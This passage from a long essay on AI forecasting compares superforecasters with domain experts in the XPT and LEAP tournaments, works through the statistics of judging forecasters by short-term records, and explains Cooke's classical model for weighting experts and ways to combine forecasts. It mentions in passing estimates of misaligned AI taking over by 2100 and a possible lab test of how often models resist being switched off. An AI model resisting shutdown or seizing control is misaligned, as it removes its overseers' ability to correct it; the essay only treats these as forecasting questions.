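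According to a review by Open Philanthropy, forecasters in an older tournament with prize money on the forecasting site Metaculus also underestimated progress on benchmarks. Open Philanthropy adds that the site's forecasts on AI questions had been better than chance but less accurate than its forecasts in general.

### Are superforecasters poor guides to AI?

Some people in AI safety think that superforecasters' opinions about AI should count for almost nothing. They argue that superforecasters earned their reputation on geopolitics, have repeatedly underestimated AI, and often don't know the main arguments about where it is heading. The evidence supports the claim that they have underestimated AI. In the XPT, superforecasters gave all four AI outcomes lower probabilities than the experts did, and Todd found the same tendency in more recent forecasts.

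A listener can work out how much the XPT results should change his mind. Suppose he starts out undecided about which group's probabilities to use for AI. Each outcome multiplies the odds in favour of the experts by the ratio of the two groups' probabilities. If the four outcomes were independent, the odds would become

(21.4 / 9.3) × (25.0 / 7.2) × (43.5 / 20.1) × (8.6 / 2.3) ≈ 65.

These odds of 65 to 1 for the experts are too high, because the four outcomes are not independent. AI systems improved at mathematics, exams and reading for many of the same reasons, including larger training runs and better methods, so anyone who misjudged that one trend was likely to get all four questions wrong. Treating the outcomes as a single observation, with the typical ratio of 2.8, gives odds of only 2.8 to 1, or 74%. The right odds are somewhere in between. LEAP's later misses mostly concern the same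 trend, so they add less evidence than independent misses would.

The experts may also have done better because they tend to expect technological change, rather than because they know more about AI. XPT's experts were more overoptimistic than the superforecasters about hydrogen and carbon capture. Someone who always predicts fast progress will look skilled in a period of fast progress. Distinguishing this tendency from skill requires AI questions on which progress was slower than expected, and there have been few of those in the last few years.

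A more basic objection is that benchmark scores do not measure AI's effects on society. Epoch AI gives the example of Ege Erdil, who accepts that scores will rise quickly but thinks they are a poor measure of progress towards human-level AI. Superforecasters could likewise be right about how slowly companies and governments change, even if they were wrong about an exam score. The small effects on GDP and employment so far support their view. However, their forecast of revenue at OpenAI and Anthropic was too low, which counts against them because customers pay for AI that they find useful. Most of their forecasts about society have not resolved, and in XPT, participants' accuracy on short-term questions had no clear link with their estimates of long-term risk.

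If superforecasters are too cautious about AI, the experts in XPT are a better alternative than company leaders, because the experts answered the same questions as the superforecasters under the same rules. Company leaders have not put probabilities on a common set of questions as the other groups have, and Musk's forecast for 2025 failed.

Forecasts often differ more within each group than between groups. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a quarter of LEAP's superforecasters predicted that AI would score at least 60% by 2030, while the median expert predicted 33%. Someone who dismissed all superforecasters as too cautious would also dismiss these high forecasts. The institute says it wants to identify the most accurate panellists on such questions and see what they believe about other topics.

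XPT's next large set of questions resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and domain experts 9%. If he does, it will be strong evidence for the experts, who gave it nine times the probability. If he doesn't, it will be only weak evidence for the superforecasters, because they gave that outcome 99% and the experts gave it 91%, a ratio of 1.09.

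## What a short-term record says about long-range forecasts

Ajeya Cotra came third out of 421 people who forecast what AI would do in 2025. That ranking doesn't necessarily mean her view of AI in 2050 deserves more trust than other people's. Many people similarly extend their trust in superforecasters to long-range forecasts, though superforecasters earned their reputation on geopolitical questions that usually resolved within months.

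A good short-term record is a reason to trust someone's long-range forecasts only if it contains enough questions to separate skill from luck, those questions don't all depend on the same cause, and the skill carries over to longer-range and vaguer questions.

### How many questions it takes

Suppose that events of a certain kind have a true chance of 70%. A gives each of them 70%, and B gives each of them 50%. When an event happens, A's Brier score is 0.09 and B's is 0.25, so A does better by 0.16. When it doesn't happen, A scores 0.49 and B still scores 0.25, so A does worse by 0.24. A's average advantage per question is

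0.7 × 0.16 − 0.3 × 0.24 = 0.04.

The two possible results are 0.40 apart, so the standard deviation of A's advantage is 0.40 × √(0.7 × 0.3), or about 0.18. Luck therefore affects the score on a single question more than four times as much as A's skill does.

Over n independent questions, the typical amount of luck left in the average (the standard error) is 0.18 / √n. Researchers usually want a difference of at least two standard errors before they take it seriously. A's expected advantage reaches that level at 84 questions. Even then, A's observed advantage would fall short about half the time, because luck is as likely to reduce it as to increase it. An 80% chance of reaching two standard errors would take about 170 questions.

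Smaller differences in skill take many more questions to detect. If B had said 60% instead of 50%, it would take 336 questions for A's expected advantage to reach two standard errors, because halving the gap between the forecasts quadruples the number required.

Shorter records are still somewhat informative. Over ten questions, B would tie or beat A 35% of the time. Over 38, the number of resolved questions in XPT, B would beat her only about 8% of the time. But these figures apply to two people chosen in advance. If all 169 participants in XPT had been equally skilled, about four would still have finished at least two standard errors better than average by chance.

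Cotra came third out of 421, and someone would have come third even if luck alone had decided the ranking. Her result is still more impressive than a stranger's would have been, because people were already naming her as someone to follow in 2022, before the result was known.

### Questions that share a cause

Like XPT's four AI outcomes, most AI questions share causes, so a forecaster may get credit several times for one good guess.

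If A's advantages on any two questions have a correlation of r, then n questions provide only as much information as

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.1, 38 questions count as 38 / 4.7, or about 8.

| Correlation between questions | What 38 questions count as | The most that any number can count as |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 38 | No limit |
| 0.01 | 28 | 100 |
| 0.05 | 13 | 20 |
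| 0.1 | 8 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 3 | 3.3 |

The effective number of independent questions can't exceed 1/r, where r is the correlation between questions, because luck that affects every question doesn't average out. At a correlation of 0.1, a thousand questions would count as fewer than ten independent ones, and A's expected advantage over B could never reach two standard errors, however many questions were added. Reaching two standard errors would require a correlation below 1/84, or about 0.012.

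These correlations are only illustrative. XPT's questions ranged from hydrogen prices to bioweapons, so they probably had less in common than a set of AI benchmarks would. For its four AI outcomes, a correlation of 0.5 seems possible, which would make them equivalent to 1.6 independent questions. If the four outcomes were independent, the odds in favour of the experts' probabilities would be 65 to 1. As a rough estimate, a correlation of 0.5 would cut those odds to about 5 to 1.

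A better record would include questions whose outcomes have different causes, such as how many power stations get built or how courts rule on AI's mistakes, rather than ten more benchmarks from the same year, which would add very little.

### Whether the skill carries over

Sarma and colleagues contrast forecasting whether an AI will score above 90% on a particular exam by 2025 with forecasting when AI will reach human-level intelligence. A forecaster can be well calibrated on questions like the first but badly calibrated on questions like the second. She can forecast the exam score by extending the trend in earlier scores, but to forecast human-level intelligence she also has to decide what counts as human-level and which trends matter.

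According to the blog Astral Codex Ten, experts and superforecasters in the XPT gave similar answers when there was plenty of past data, as on global warming and how often the World Health Organization would declare an emergency. They disagreed about nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI, which had little or no precedent. Superforecasters are good at working out how often similar events have happened, which helps much less when there are no similar events.

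In a post on the tournament's AI forecasts, the Forecasting Research Institute says there is limited evidence that superforecasters' accuracy extends to long-range questions or to AI. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, note that feedback on such forecasts comes slowly and that good proxies are hard to find. A good proxy is something people can check soon that reliably indicates how the distant question will turn out.

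The Forecasting Research Institute looked for a link between XPT participants' accuracy on the 38 resolved questions and their estimates of long-term risks. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. The institute also divided participants into four groups by accuracy and compared their median estimates of risk by 2100. The more accurate groups did not consistently give higher or lower estimates, so a listener who followed only the most accurate participants would have had no clear reason to become more or less worried.

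A lack of correlation between forecasters' short-term accuracy and the size of their long-range risk estimates doesn't show that short-term skill fails to carry over. Suppose the best possible estimate of some risk is 1%. Skilled forecasters might say about 1%, while unskilled ones give anything from 0.01% to 30%. Short-term accuracy would then predict long-range accuracy well, yet it could have no correlation with the size of the estimate, because the unskilled forecasters err in both directions. To test whether the skill carries over, researchers would need to know how the long-range questions turned out.

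The analysis could also have missed a modest correlation. With 169 people, a correlation has to reach about 0.15 to be significant. If luck explained three-quarters of the differences in accuracy, a true correlation of 0.25 would appear as only about 0.125.

The accuracy scores also covered topics other than AI, such as hydrogen and nuclear weapons, so a participant could score well overall while being badly wrong about AI. On the four AI outcomes, the domain experts were more accurate than the superforecasters and also gave higher estimates of the risk from AI. This is a single comparison between two groups that differ in many other ways, but it suggests that accuracy about AI could be linked to estimates of AI risk even if overall accuracy is not.

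The 2030 questions will allow a more direct test, because the institute can check whether participants who were accurate over the first three years were also accurate over eight. Some of these questions have little to do with AI benchmarks, such as how many international health emergencies with at least 10,000 deaths will be declared by 2030. Both groups expect about two. If the participants' skill fades between three years and eight, it will be hard to justify relying on it for forecasts about 2100. Even if it lasts, relying on those forecasts will still require assuming that the skill extends to 78 years.

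### The disagreement about extinction

Astral Codex Ten reports that XPT's two groups disagreed widely about extinction, defined as fewer than 5,000 people left alive. In 2022, the median domain expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. For extinction from any cause, the estimates were about 6% and 1%.

Both groups thought AI risk should be a priority for additional funding. The superforecasters thought AI was about ten times as likely as nuclear weapons to cause extinction, but less likely to cause a catastrophe, meaning the death of over 10% of humanity within a five-year period. They put the chance of such a catastrophe by 2100 at 4% for nuclear weapons and 2.13% for AI.

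Participants argued about these questions for four months and had incentives to share their best arguments. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that neither side changed the other's views much, which it says would be puzzling if participants were weighing the evidence as Bayes' rule requires. The paper attributes this to people's tendency to look for evidence that supports what they already think, especially when they face little risk of an embarrassing result. It also notes that the participants most worried about AI made particularly extreme forecasts only over the long range, and that they overestimated how worried the others were.

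The long-range forecasts have another possible explanation. Someone who expects AI to begin rapidly improving itself in 2035 should make fairly ordinary forecasts for 2024 and extreme ones for 2100. Her theory may be wrong, but she can hold it without ignoring evidence. Her mistake about what the others believed is harder to explain this way. And if people cling to their views when feedback is far away, the superforecasters would do so as well as the experts.

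Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who was more worried about AI than most, has a more practical explanation. In an account quoted by Astral Codex Ten, he says the organisers spread the discussion over 59 questions and asked participants to concentrate on at least 15. He would rather have spent the time on when AI would become dangerous and how suddenly it would pass human ability.

Many of the superforecasters McCluskey met suspected that recent progress in AI was the same kind of hype that had led to earlier disappointments. Sceptics also pointed to technologies such as the internet, which had affected economic growth less than people predicted. McCluskey couldn't get them to look closely enough at the recent progress to see why he disagreed. His main success was with someone who found it very mysterious how an AI could understand causality, and who became less sure after McCluskey recommended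 the work of the computer scientist Judea Pearl.

McCluskey also did not notice anyone with substantial expertise in machine learning, though he dealt with only a small fraction of the participants. If the others were similar, the tournament compared superforecasters with people who had published on catastrophic risks, and it provides little evidence about how superforecasters compare with the people who build AI.

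One defence of the superforecasters is that extinction by AI would probably involve a struggle for power, which is closer to geopolitics than to software. A reply is that geopolitical forecasters can draw on many past wars and elections, but nobody has seen a conflict between humans and a more capable AI.

The organisers also checked whether the superforecasters doubted the risk because they expected AI progress to stall, and concluded that this was not the main reason. In a follow-up survey, the median superforecaster's estimate of extinction risk rose from 0.38% to 1% on the assumption that AGI would exist by 2070. That is still a third of the experts' 3%, which did not assume AGI by 2070 and might have risen too if it had. Much of the disagreement must therefore be about what AGI would do once it existed.

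The 1% figure helps a listener who has learned something since 2022. He should ask what the superforecasters would say if they knew it too, as with the weather forecaster who didn't know about the cloud seeding. If he is now convinced that AGI will arrive before 2070 but otherwise wants to defer to them, he should start from 1%. But they might not have agreed that recent events called for a change. The institute went back to a few participants in May 2023, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, and most kept their forecasts.

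Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, lowered his estimate of the chance of extinction from AI from 33% to between 20% and 25% after reading the tournament's results. Measured against the experts' 3%, that is a weight of advice between 0.27 and 0.43. He didn't move further mainly because the sceptics' arguments, as McCluskey described them, seemed poor to him, though he also joked that he was following both groups' example by refusing to defer. McCluskey's description is a thin basis for discounting the superforecasters, because it is one participant's summary of arguments he rejected.

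Other forecasters with good records gave much higher estimates than XPT's superforecasters. Thirteen members of Samotsvety, a team known for its success in forecasting competitions, estimated a 25% chance that misaligned AI would take over by 2100, assuming no earlier catastrophe. Users of the forecasting site Metaculus put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 6% in summer 2022 and 15% a year later. The questions differ, and a takeover might not kill anyone, but the gaps are too large to treat "what good forecasters think" as a single number.

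Waiting until 2100 may not show which group forecast better either. If humanity goes extinct, no one will be left to compare the forecasts. If it survives, that result will only slightly favor the superforecasters, who gave survival a 99.62% chance compared with the experts' 97%, a ratio of 1.03.

### What large misses still reveal

In their 2026 review of AGI forecasting, Sarma and colleagues observe that AI researchers know the subject and superforecasters are skilled at forecasting, but find "no empirical basis" for deciding how much weight to give each group. The review is not systematic, and it cites only a 2015 book on superforecasting for this claim, which predates XPT. But they are right that nobody can yet compare the two groups' accuracy on AGI itself.

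Sarma and colleagues also take the failure of the two groups in the XPT to agree as a sign that short-term forecasting skill may not carry over to transformative events. That doesn't follow, since one group may have been right because of its short-term skill.

A stronger objection to their conclusion is that large misses on AI are evidence about a forecaster's beliefs, whether or not forecasting skill carries over to long-range questions. A forecast for 2050 usually depends on a view of how fast AI improves. If that view also led someone to give AI a 2.3% chance of winning a gold medal at the mathematical olympiad by 2025, it probably underestimated the speed of progress. Any other forecast that depends on it then needs correcting, even one about a date decades away.

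XPT's organisers used participants' short-range beliefs to estimate a long-range date. They put participants' forecasts of computing prices, spending and algorithmic efficiency into Cotra's model of when there would be enough computing power to train transformative AI. Cotra's own figures gave a median date of 2050 when she published the model in 2020, and 2040 two years later. The superforecasters' median figures gave about 2090.

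Some of those figures soon looked wrong. The median superforecaster expected the most expensive training run by 2024 to cost $35 million, and the median expert expected $65 million. According to a leak cited by Astral Codex Ten, GPT-4, released in March 2023, cost $63 million to train. Anyone who had accepted 2090 because of the superforecasters' figures therefore had a reason to choose an earlier date.

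A wrong short-term forecast counts against a long-range one only to the extent that the long-range forecast depends on the same mistaken belief. With the superforecasters' own figures, the model implied roughly a 35% chance that by 2070 there would be transformative AI, which the survey defined as AI that makes the world economy grow by more than 15% in a year. But when the organisers asked them directly, their median answer was 3.75%. They must have had other reasons for doubt, which better figures for computing costs would not have removed.

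The kind of mistake a forecaster made also matters. The organisers found little or no difference between the experts' and superforecasters' forecasts of AI benchmark scores for 2030. Yet the experts gave about two to three times as much probability to the scores that AI reached by 2025. Perhaps the groups had similar best guesses and the experts left more room for surprises. If so, the superforecasters were mainly overconfident, and a listener should widen their range of dates as well as move it earlier.

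Early results can be unfair in different ways to forecasters who expected fast progress to continue and to those who didn't. A forecast that AI won't do something before 2040 is proved wrong as soon as AI does it, while a forecast that it will can't be proved wrong until 2040, so any list of failed forecasts compiled before then will contain too many cautious ones. XPT's scored questions avoid much of this problem because participants answered the same questions and gave probabilities.

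Suppose a listener takes the odds of about 5 to 1 from XPT's four AI outcomes, so he is 84% confident that the experts understood near-term AI progress better than the superforecasters did. He thinks there is a 40% chance that this understanding decides which group is closer about AI in 2050, and that otherwise it is a toss-up. His confidence that the experts are closer about 2050 should be

0.4 × 0.84 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.64.

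For extinction, he might use 10% instead of 40%, because a mathematics score is weak evidence of whether an AI would turn on people or whether they could stop it. His confidence in the experts would then be only 53%.

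## Weighting experts by their answers to test questions

Most AI experts have no record of scored forecasts, and building a useful one takes years. In 1988 Roger Cooke, a mathematician at Delft University of Technology, and two colleagues proposed a quicker test. An analyst asks a panel of experts the questions that nobody can answer yet, and also test questions from the same field whose answers the analyst knows or will soon learn. The better an expert does on the test questions, the more weight her answers get in the combined forecast. Her titles and publications don't affect the weight, which seems wise given Burgman's finding that status among colleagues was a poor guide to accuracy.

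Cooke named the method the classical model, after classical hypothesis testing in statistics. *TU Delft expert judgment data base* (Cooke and Goossens, 2008) describes a typical study. The analyst tries out the questions on one expert, then gathers the panel to discuss the subject and practise on about five test questions. Each expert then answers alone, in a session of at most half a day, because people tire after about two hours. Most of the studies in the database took one to three months of working time. *An in-depth perspective on the Classical Model* (Hanea and Nane) also describes the method as fairly demanding.

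### From answers to weights

For each question, an expert gives three values. Suppose the question is how many of a benchmark's 100 problems the best AI system will solve next March. If she answers 40, 50 and 60, she gives a 5% chance to 40 or fewer, a 50% chance to 50 or fewer and a 95% chance to 60 or fewer.

Her three values divide the possible answers into four ranges, with probabilities of 5%, 45%, 45% and 5%. If she is well calibrated, the true answers to her test questions should fall into the four ranges in about those proportions. Let p₁ to p₄ be the four probabilities and s₁ to s₄ the shares of true answers that actually fall into each range. The model measures the mismatch by the relative information

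I = Σ sᵢ ln(sᵢ / pᵢ),

where an empty range adds nothing. A perfect match gives zero. For a perfectly calibrated expert who answers N independent questions, 2N × I roughly follows a chi-squared distribution with 3 degrees of freedom, a standard curve for how large such mismatches get by luck. The calibration score is the chance that a perfectly calibrated expert would show a mismatch at least as large as this expert's, so higher is better.

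Take two experts who each answer ten test questions.

| | Lowest range | Second range | Third range | Highest range | 2N × I | Calibration score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected if perfectly calibrated | 0.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 0.5 | | |
| Expert A | 1 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 0.89 | 0.83 |
| Expert B | 4 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 27.3 | 0.000005 |

For A, I is 0.2 × ln 2 + 0.8 × ln(0.4 / 0.45), or 0.044, and multiplying by 20 gives 0.89. Her score of 0.83 is the highest possible on ten questions, because a perfect score would require a fractional number of answers in each range. B was 90% sure of ranges that missed the truth eight times out of ten, and a perfectly calibrated expert would do that badly about five times in a million.

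An expert could avoid misses by giving enormous ranges, so a second score rewards narrow ones. For each question, the analyst takes the smallest interval that contains every expert's values and the true answer, and extends it at both ends, usually by 10%. If the expert's four ranges take up shares r₁ to r₄ of this interval, her information score on the question is

Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ / rᵢ).

On an interval from 0 to 100, the answers 40, 50 and 60 score 1.15. Narrower answers of 45, 50 and 55 score 1.76, and wider answers of 20, 50 and 80 score 0.23. The analyst averages the scores over all questions and uses a logarithmic scale for quantities that might differ by factors of ten or more.

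An expert's weight is her calibration score multiplied by her information score, or zero if her calibration score is below a cut-off. Credentials such as a Nobel Prize do not affect the weight. Suppose A's information score is 1.15 and B's is 1.76, and multiplying these by their calibration scores gives 0.95 for A and 0.000009 for B. Even without a cut-off, B would get about 0.001% of the total weight.

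The cut-off is there to keep experts honest, because with it an expert who answers a long series of questions can expect the most weight by giving the values she really believes. The theory doesn't set the level of the cut-off, so the analyst normally tries different levels and keeps the one at which the combined forecast scores best on the test questions. Willy Aspinall, who has run many of these panels, prefers a cut-off low enough to give everybody some weight. Cooke (2008), in *Response to discussants*, says this doesn't really fit the theory but has worked well in practice.

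Finally, the analyst takes a weighted average of the experts' probabilities. Averaging their values instead would be a mistake. Suppose two experts with equal weight estimate when AI will reach some capability, and one gives 2028, 2030 and 2032 while the other gives 2058, 2060 and 2062. Averaging the probabilities gives about a 50% chance of a date around 2030 and the same chance of one around 2060. Averaging the values gives 2043, 2045 and 2047, a confident forecast of a period that both experts consider very unlikely. *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (Colson and Cooke, 2017) reports that averaging values produced forecasts that failed a standard calibration test in 18 of 33 studies.

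### What happened on real panels

By 2006 analysts had run 45 panels with test questions, on subjects from nuclear accidents and volcanoes to food poisoning and share options. Cooke and Goossens compared each panel's weighted forecast with one that gave every expert equal weight, scoring both by the product of calibration and information. The weighted forecast scored higher on 44 of the 45 panels. On 27 it also beat the best individual expert. On another 15, one expert received all the weight, so the combined forecast was that person's.

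Colson and Cooke report in *Expert elicitation using the classical model to validate experts* that fewer than a third of the individual experts on 33 later panels were statistically accurate on the test questions. The best expert's calibration score on a panel was typically hundreds of thousands of times the worst expert's. With ten questions, a few extra misses are enough to produce such a ratio, as A and B illustrate.

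The method depends on finding good test questions. In a Dutch study of flood defences, experts estimated how far measured water levels would differ from predictions. The test questions were about levels roughly two metres above the baseline. The real questions were about levels more than 3.5 metres above it, which are rarer but involve the same rivers and the same kind of prediction.

A property firm wanted forecasts of rents for its own buildings from a panel of three portfolio managers and two risk analysts. The test questions were about office rents in large Dutch cities. One portfolio manager got all the weight. A risk analyst gave the narrowest ranges but had a calibration score of 0.00006. According to Cooke's figures, when the forecasts were compared with actual rents a year later, the weighted forecast had a calibration score of 0.35, against 0.18 for the equally weighted one, and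 was about four times as informative.

Even so, the middle values of the equally weighted forecast were slightly closer to the true answers on the test questions. But they were mostly too high, and the calibration score penalises errors that fall mostly in one direction, even when they are small.

Other panels had less success. Experts in a study of space debris had to estimate how many tracked pieces had entered orbit in particular years between 1961 and 1986, so that their forecasts for the next ten years could be weighted. They didn't know the yearly figures and assumed steady growth, but the numbers varied almost at random. Cooke and Goossens judge that these questions tested knowledge the experts didn't have. On a panel about how radioactive material moves through soil, all the experts scored very badly, and so did every method of combining their judgments.

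### Do the weights work on new questions?

Most of these comparisons used the same test questions to set the weights and to judge the results. This favors the weighted forecasts, because the weights were chosen to fit those answers. To test the model on questions not used to set the weights, Clemen (2008), in *Comment on Cooke's classical method*, removed one test question at a time, set the weights on the rest, and checked the forecast for the removed question. The weighted forecasts did better in 9 of 14 studies, which could easily be luck.

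Cooke replied that removing questions one at a time is unfair to his method. He later illustrated this with two experts who forecast coin tosses, one giving heads an 80% chance and the other 20%. After equal numbers of heads and tails, they deserve equal weight, and their combined forecast is 50%. If the analyst removes one tail, the expert who expects heads gets four times the other's weight, and the combined forecast gives the missing tail only a 32% chance. Removing a head has the opposite effect, so either removal shifts weight to the expert who thought the missing result less likely.

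The objection is sound, but the example also shows how unstable the weights can be. In a study of how radioactive material spreads through the air, the leading expert's share of the weight could range from 41% to 100% depending on which one of the 23 test questions was removed.

Cooke's alternative was to set the weights on one half of the test questions and check them on the other. He did this in both directions for 13 studies with at least 16 test questions each, and the weighted forecasts won 20 of the 26 comparisons. The two comparisons within a study aren't independent, because they use the same experts. Counting each study once, the weighted forecasts won both comparisons in nine studies, lost both in two and split the other two. If the two methods were equally good, the chance of at least nine wins in the eleven studies without a split would be about 3%, so this is still fairly good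 evidence for weighting.

Later researchers tried many more ways of splitting the test questions, which are also called seed variables. *The effect of the number of seed variables* (Eggstaff, Mazzuchi and Sarkani, 2014) used every possible split in 62 studies. Colson and Cooke adapted the code from that paper for 33 newer studies and concentrated on splits that used 80% of the questions to set the weights.

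| Test | How it used the questions | Weighted forecast ahead of equal weights |
|---|---|---|
| Cooke and Goossens | The same questions set and tested the weights | 44 of 45 panels |
| Clemen | Removed one question at a time | 9 of 14 studies |
| Cooke | Half the questions tested weights set on the other half | 20 of 26 comparisons |
| Eggstaff and colleagues | Every possible split | 45 of 62 studies |
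| Colson and Cooke | 80% of the questions set the weights | 26 of 33 studies |

The evidence for the weights is therefore better than Clemen's test suggested, but the advantage is smaller on new questions. In the 33 newer studies, the weighted forecast typically scored 3.4 times as high as the equally weighted forecast on the questions that set the weights, but only 1.4 times as high on the others. Cooke, who invented the method, took part in several of these tests, but Eggstaff and colleagues tested it without him and also found an advantage. Lin and Cheng removed questions one at a time, as Clemen had, and found a significant advantage in an analysis of 28 studies but not in a later analysis of 40.

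The advantage on new questions comes entirely from narrower ranges. When Colson and Cooke used 80% of the questions to set the weights, the weighted forecasts had twice the information of the equally weighted ones but only 75% of their calibration score. Multiplying the two scores clearly favors the weighted forecasts. Whether to accept slightly worse calibration for much narrower ranges depends on the decision. An investor choosing between projects may want the narrower forecast, but a government preparing for an unusually early AI breakthrough might prefer the wider one, because a range that is too narrow could leave out the case it needs to plan for.

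The weights also worked better when the panel included at least one well-calibrated expert. If the best expert's calibration score was above 0.05, the weighted forecast typically scored 1.54 times as high on new questions as the equally weighted forecast, compared with 1.14 times as high otherwise. The number of experts made no clear difference.

Critics and defenders also disagree about what a good forecast is. Some researchers tested the model using the Brier score. *Validating Expert Judgment with the Classical Model* (Cooke 2013) argues against this with an example of two weather forecasters who each spread 1,000 forecasts evenly over ten probabilities from 5% to 95%. For the first, it rains exactly as often as she predicts. For the second, it never rains when he gives less than 50% and always rains when he gives more. He is badly calibrated, but his Brier score of 0.083 is better than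 her 0.168, because lower scores are better.

Cooke criticizes the Brier score for this, but anyone deciding whether to carry an umbrella should prefer the second forecaster. The classical model would give him almost no weight. It would also give almost no weight to an AI expert who predicted every development in the right order but dated each one two years too late, although a listener could correct her dates by subtracting two years.

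### What ten questions can't show

Most studies use about ten test questions, enough to expose B but too few to separate good experts from fairly good ones. Cooke considers an expert whose 90% ranges contain the truth only 60% of the time. This expert has a 24% chance of getting a better calibration score than a perfectly calibrated one on five questions, and a 14% chance on ten.

Milder overconfidence is much harder to detect. If an expert's 90% ranges contain the truth 80% of the time, Cooke calculates that 50 questions are too few to reliably distinguish her from a perfectly calibrated expert. Expert A may be one such case, since two of her ten ranges missed. If she kept missing at that rate for 100 questions, her calibration score would fall from 0.83 to about 0.03.

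### Choosing test questions for AI

Suppose a government wants to know when AI will automate most AI research. An analyst could ask each member of a panel for their 5%, 50% and 95% dates and add ten or more test questions about the next six months. The table lists some possible test questions.

| Test question | Connection with automated research | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| The best AI score on a new benchmark of research tasks | Automated research needs similar skills | Scores may reach the maximum, and some problems may be faulty |
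| The computing power used in the largest training run | More computing power has helped to improve AI | Companies may keep it secret |
| The combined revenue of the leading AI companies | Customers pay for work that AI does well | Revenue also depends on prices and competition |
| How much time AI saves researchers in an experiment | It measures part of the target directly | Such experiments are slow and expensive |

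The analyst doesn't have to wait six months if somebody has already measured the answers but not published them. Burgman's workshops used unpublished experimental results. An AI company could show an analyst how its newest model performed, and the analyst could then test experts from outside the company. The company's own staff could not take part because they might know the answers, so the test would exclude the people with the most recent evidence about AI.

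If the panel has to wait for the test questions to resolve, AI may change so much in the meantime that the panel's long-range answers go out of date. The analyst can then keep the weights and ask for the long-range dates again. Experts should answer new test questions every year or so, because someone who understood the systems of 2024 may not have kept up with later ones.

One surprise can also affect many AI questions at once. Suppose a breakthrough after the experts answer pushes five of the ten true values above one expert's 95% values, while four fall into her third range and one into her second. Her calibration score is 0.0003, which would probably leave her with no weight. But the formula assumes the ten questions are independent. If they are treated as two independent questions, her score is 0.28.

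Cooke and Goossens made a similar adjustment to the flood study, where several measurements came from the same station. They counted its 47 test questions as 10 when comparing its experts with those on other panels. The adjustment brings everyone's scores closer together. For AI, the analyst would have to guess what number to use, and the guess could determine whether an expert has any influence. The guess matters less if the answers to the questions have different causes.

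Experts might also do well on the test without special knowledge. One of the 45 panels forecast the Amsterdam stock exchange's opening level from the previous day's close. Its experts were very well calibrated, but they did no better than a rule based on past averages. An AI forecaster could extend last year's trend, add a sensible range, and earn a high weight. That weight would be little evidence about whether the trend will continue until AI can do research by itself. The analyst could enter the trend rule as an extra member of the panel. Experts who can't beat it may still be worth hearing, but they haven't shown that they know anything beyond the trend.

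A panel can be small (the 33 newer panels had only 4 to 21 members each), but it is harder to find people who know about every part of a broad forecast. For the forecast about accountants' jobs, the analyst could run a separate panel on each part. A machine learning researcher might then get most of the weight on capability and none on adoption. Some versions of the model also weight each question separately, so an expert who is unfamiliar with a question and gives a wide range has less influence on that question.

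Dates don't always fit the format. Someone who gives AGI an 80% chance by 2100, much as LEAP's median expert did, can't give a 95% date before then, and if she thinks there is more than a 5% chance that it never happens, she has no 95% date. The analyst could instead ask what share of AI researchers' current work AI will be able to do in 2035, which must be between 0 and 100%.

This method is much harder to apply to forecasts of human extinction. Cooke and Goossens say that a question is suitable for expert judgement only if relevant theories and measurements exist. Their example is a chemical that nobody can ethically test on people. Experts can estimate how poisonous it is to humans from tests on other species, and the analyst can use such tests to check the experts. For AI risk, the analyst could ask how often a new model will resist being switched off in a laboratory test. But inferring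 the chance of human extinction from that result is a far bigger step than inferring a chemical's effect on one species from its effect on another, and nobody has ever checked a forecast of human extinction against the outcome.

Using easier questions from an unrelated subject wouldn't help. Cooke and Goossens cite research in which experts' scores on general knowledge questions did not predict how well they did in their own field. They recommend that an analyst who can't find relevant test questions drop performance weights and either survey the range of expert opinion or give different interest groups an equal say.

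If the test questions are relevant but much closer to the present than the target question, the analyst could move the weights closer to equal, just as a listener should discount XPT's short-term results. Suppose the classical model gives A all the weight and B none, but there is a 40% chance that skill on the test questions carries over to the target question, and if it doesn't, the two deserve equal weight. A would then get 70% of the weight and B 30%. The classical model does not include this adjustment, and the 40% is a guess.

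## Weighting forecasters by past forecasts, by peers' answers, or equally

An analyst who can't find suitable test questions still has to turn a panel's answers into one forecast. Suppose three people give a 10%, 30% and 60% chance that AI will automate most AI research by 2030. The mean is 33% and the median is 30%. The analyst could also convert the forecasts into odds of 1/9, 3/7 and 3/2 and take their geometric mean, the cube root of their product, which gives odds of 0.41, or a probability of 29%. If she trusts the person who said 10% most and uses weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the weighted mean is 21%.

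The first three methods give nearly the same result here, but one extreme forecast can make their results differ. The last column shows the results if the first person says 0.01% instead of 10%.

| Method | 10%, 30%, 60% | 0.01%, 30%, 60% |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 33% | 30% |
| Median | 30% | 30% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 29% | 4% |
| Weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 | 21% | 15% |

The geometric mean falls so far because it depends on ratios, as the logarithmic score does, and going from 10% to 0.01% divides the odds by about 1,100. Such a large fall makes sense if the first person has very strong evidence, but not if she is careless with small numbers.

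The choice of method can matter a great deal for forecasts of human extinction. If nine people say 0.1% and one says 50%, the mean is 5%, the geometric mean of odds gives 0.2% and the median is 0.1%. A government could be given any of these figures as "the experts' forecast".

Huang, Broomell and Golman explain in *Getting More Wisdom from the Crowd* that combining forecasts usually helps because people make different mistakes, which partly cancel out. In the XPT, the median forecast was far more accurate than a typical participant's.

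### Pushing the forecast away from 50%

Averaging can leave a group too cautious. Suppose all three people start at 50%, and each finds a different piece of evidence that lowers her forecast to 30%, or odds of 3 to 7. Every kind of average gives 30%. But someone who had all three pieces of evidence would multiply the odds:

(3/7)³ = 0.079,

which is a probability of 7%.

Analysts correct for this by extremising, which means pushing the combined forecast away from 50%, usually by raising its odds to a power. In the first example, squaring the odds moves the forecast from 29% to 15%. The Good Judgment Project's formula for combining its volunteers' forecasts included a similar step.

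If the three people had instead all read the same METR report, they would have only one piece of evidence between them, and 30% would be the right answer. Squaring the odds would then make the group overconfident. The table gives the expected Brier score in each case (lower is better).

| Evidence | Leave the forecast at 30% | Square the odds, giving 16% |
|---|---|---|
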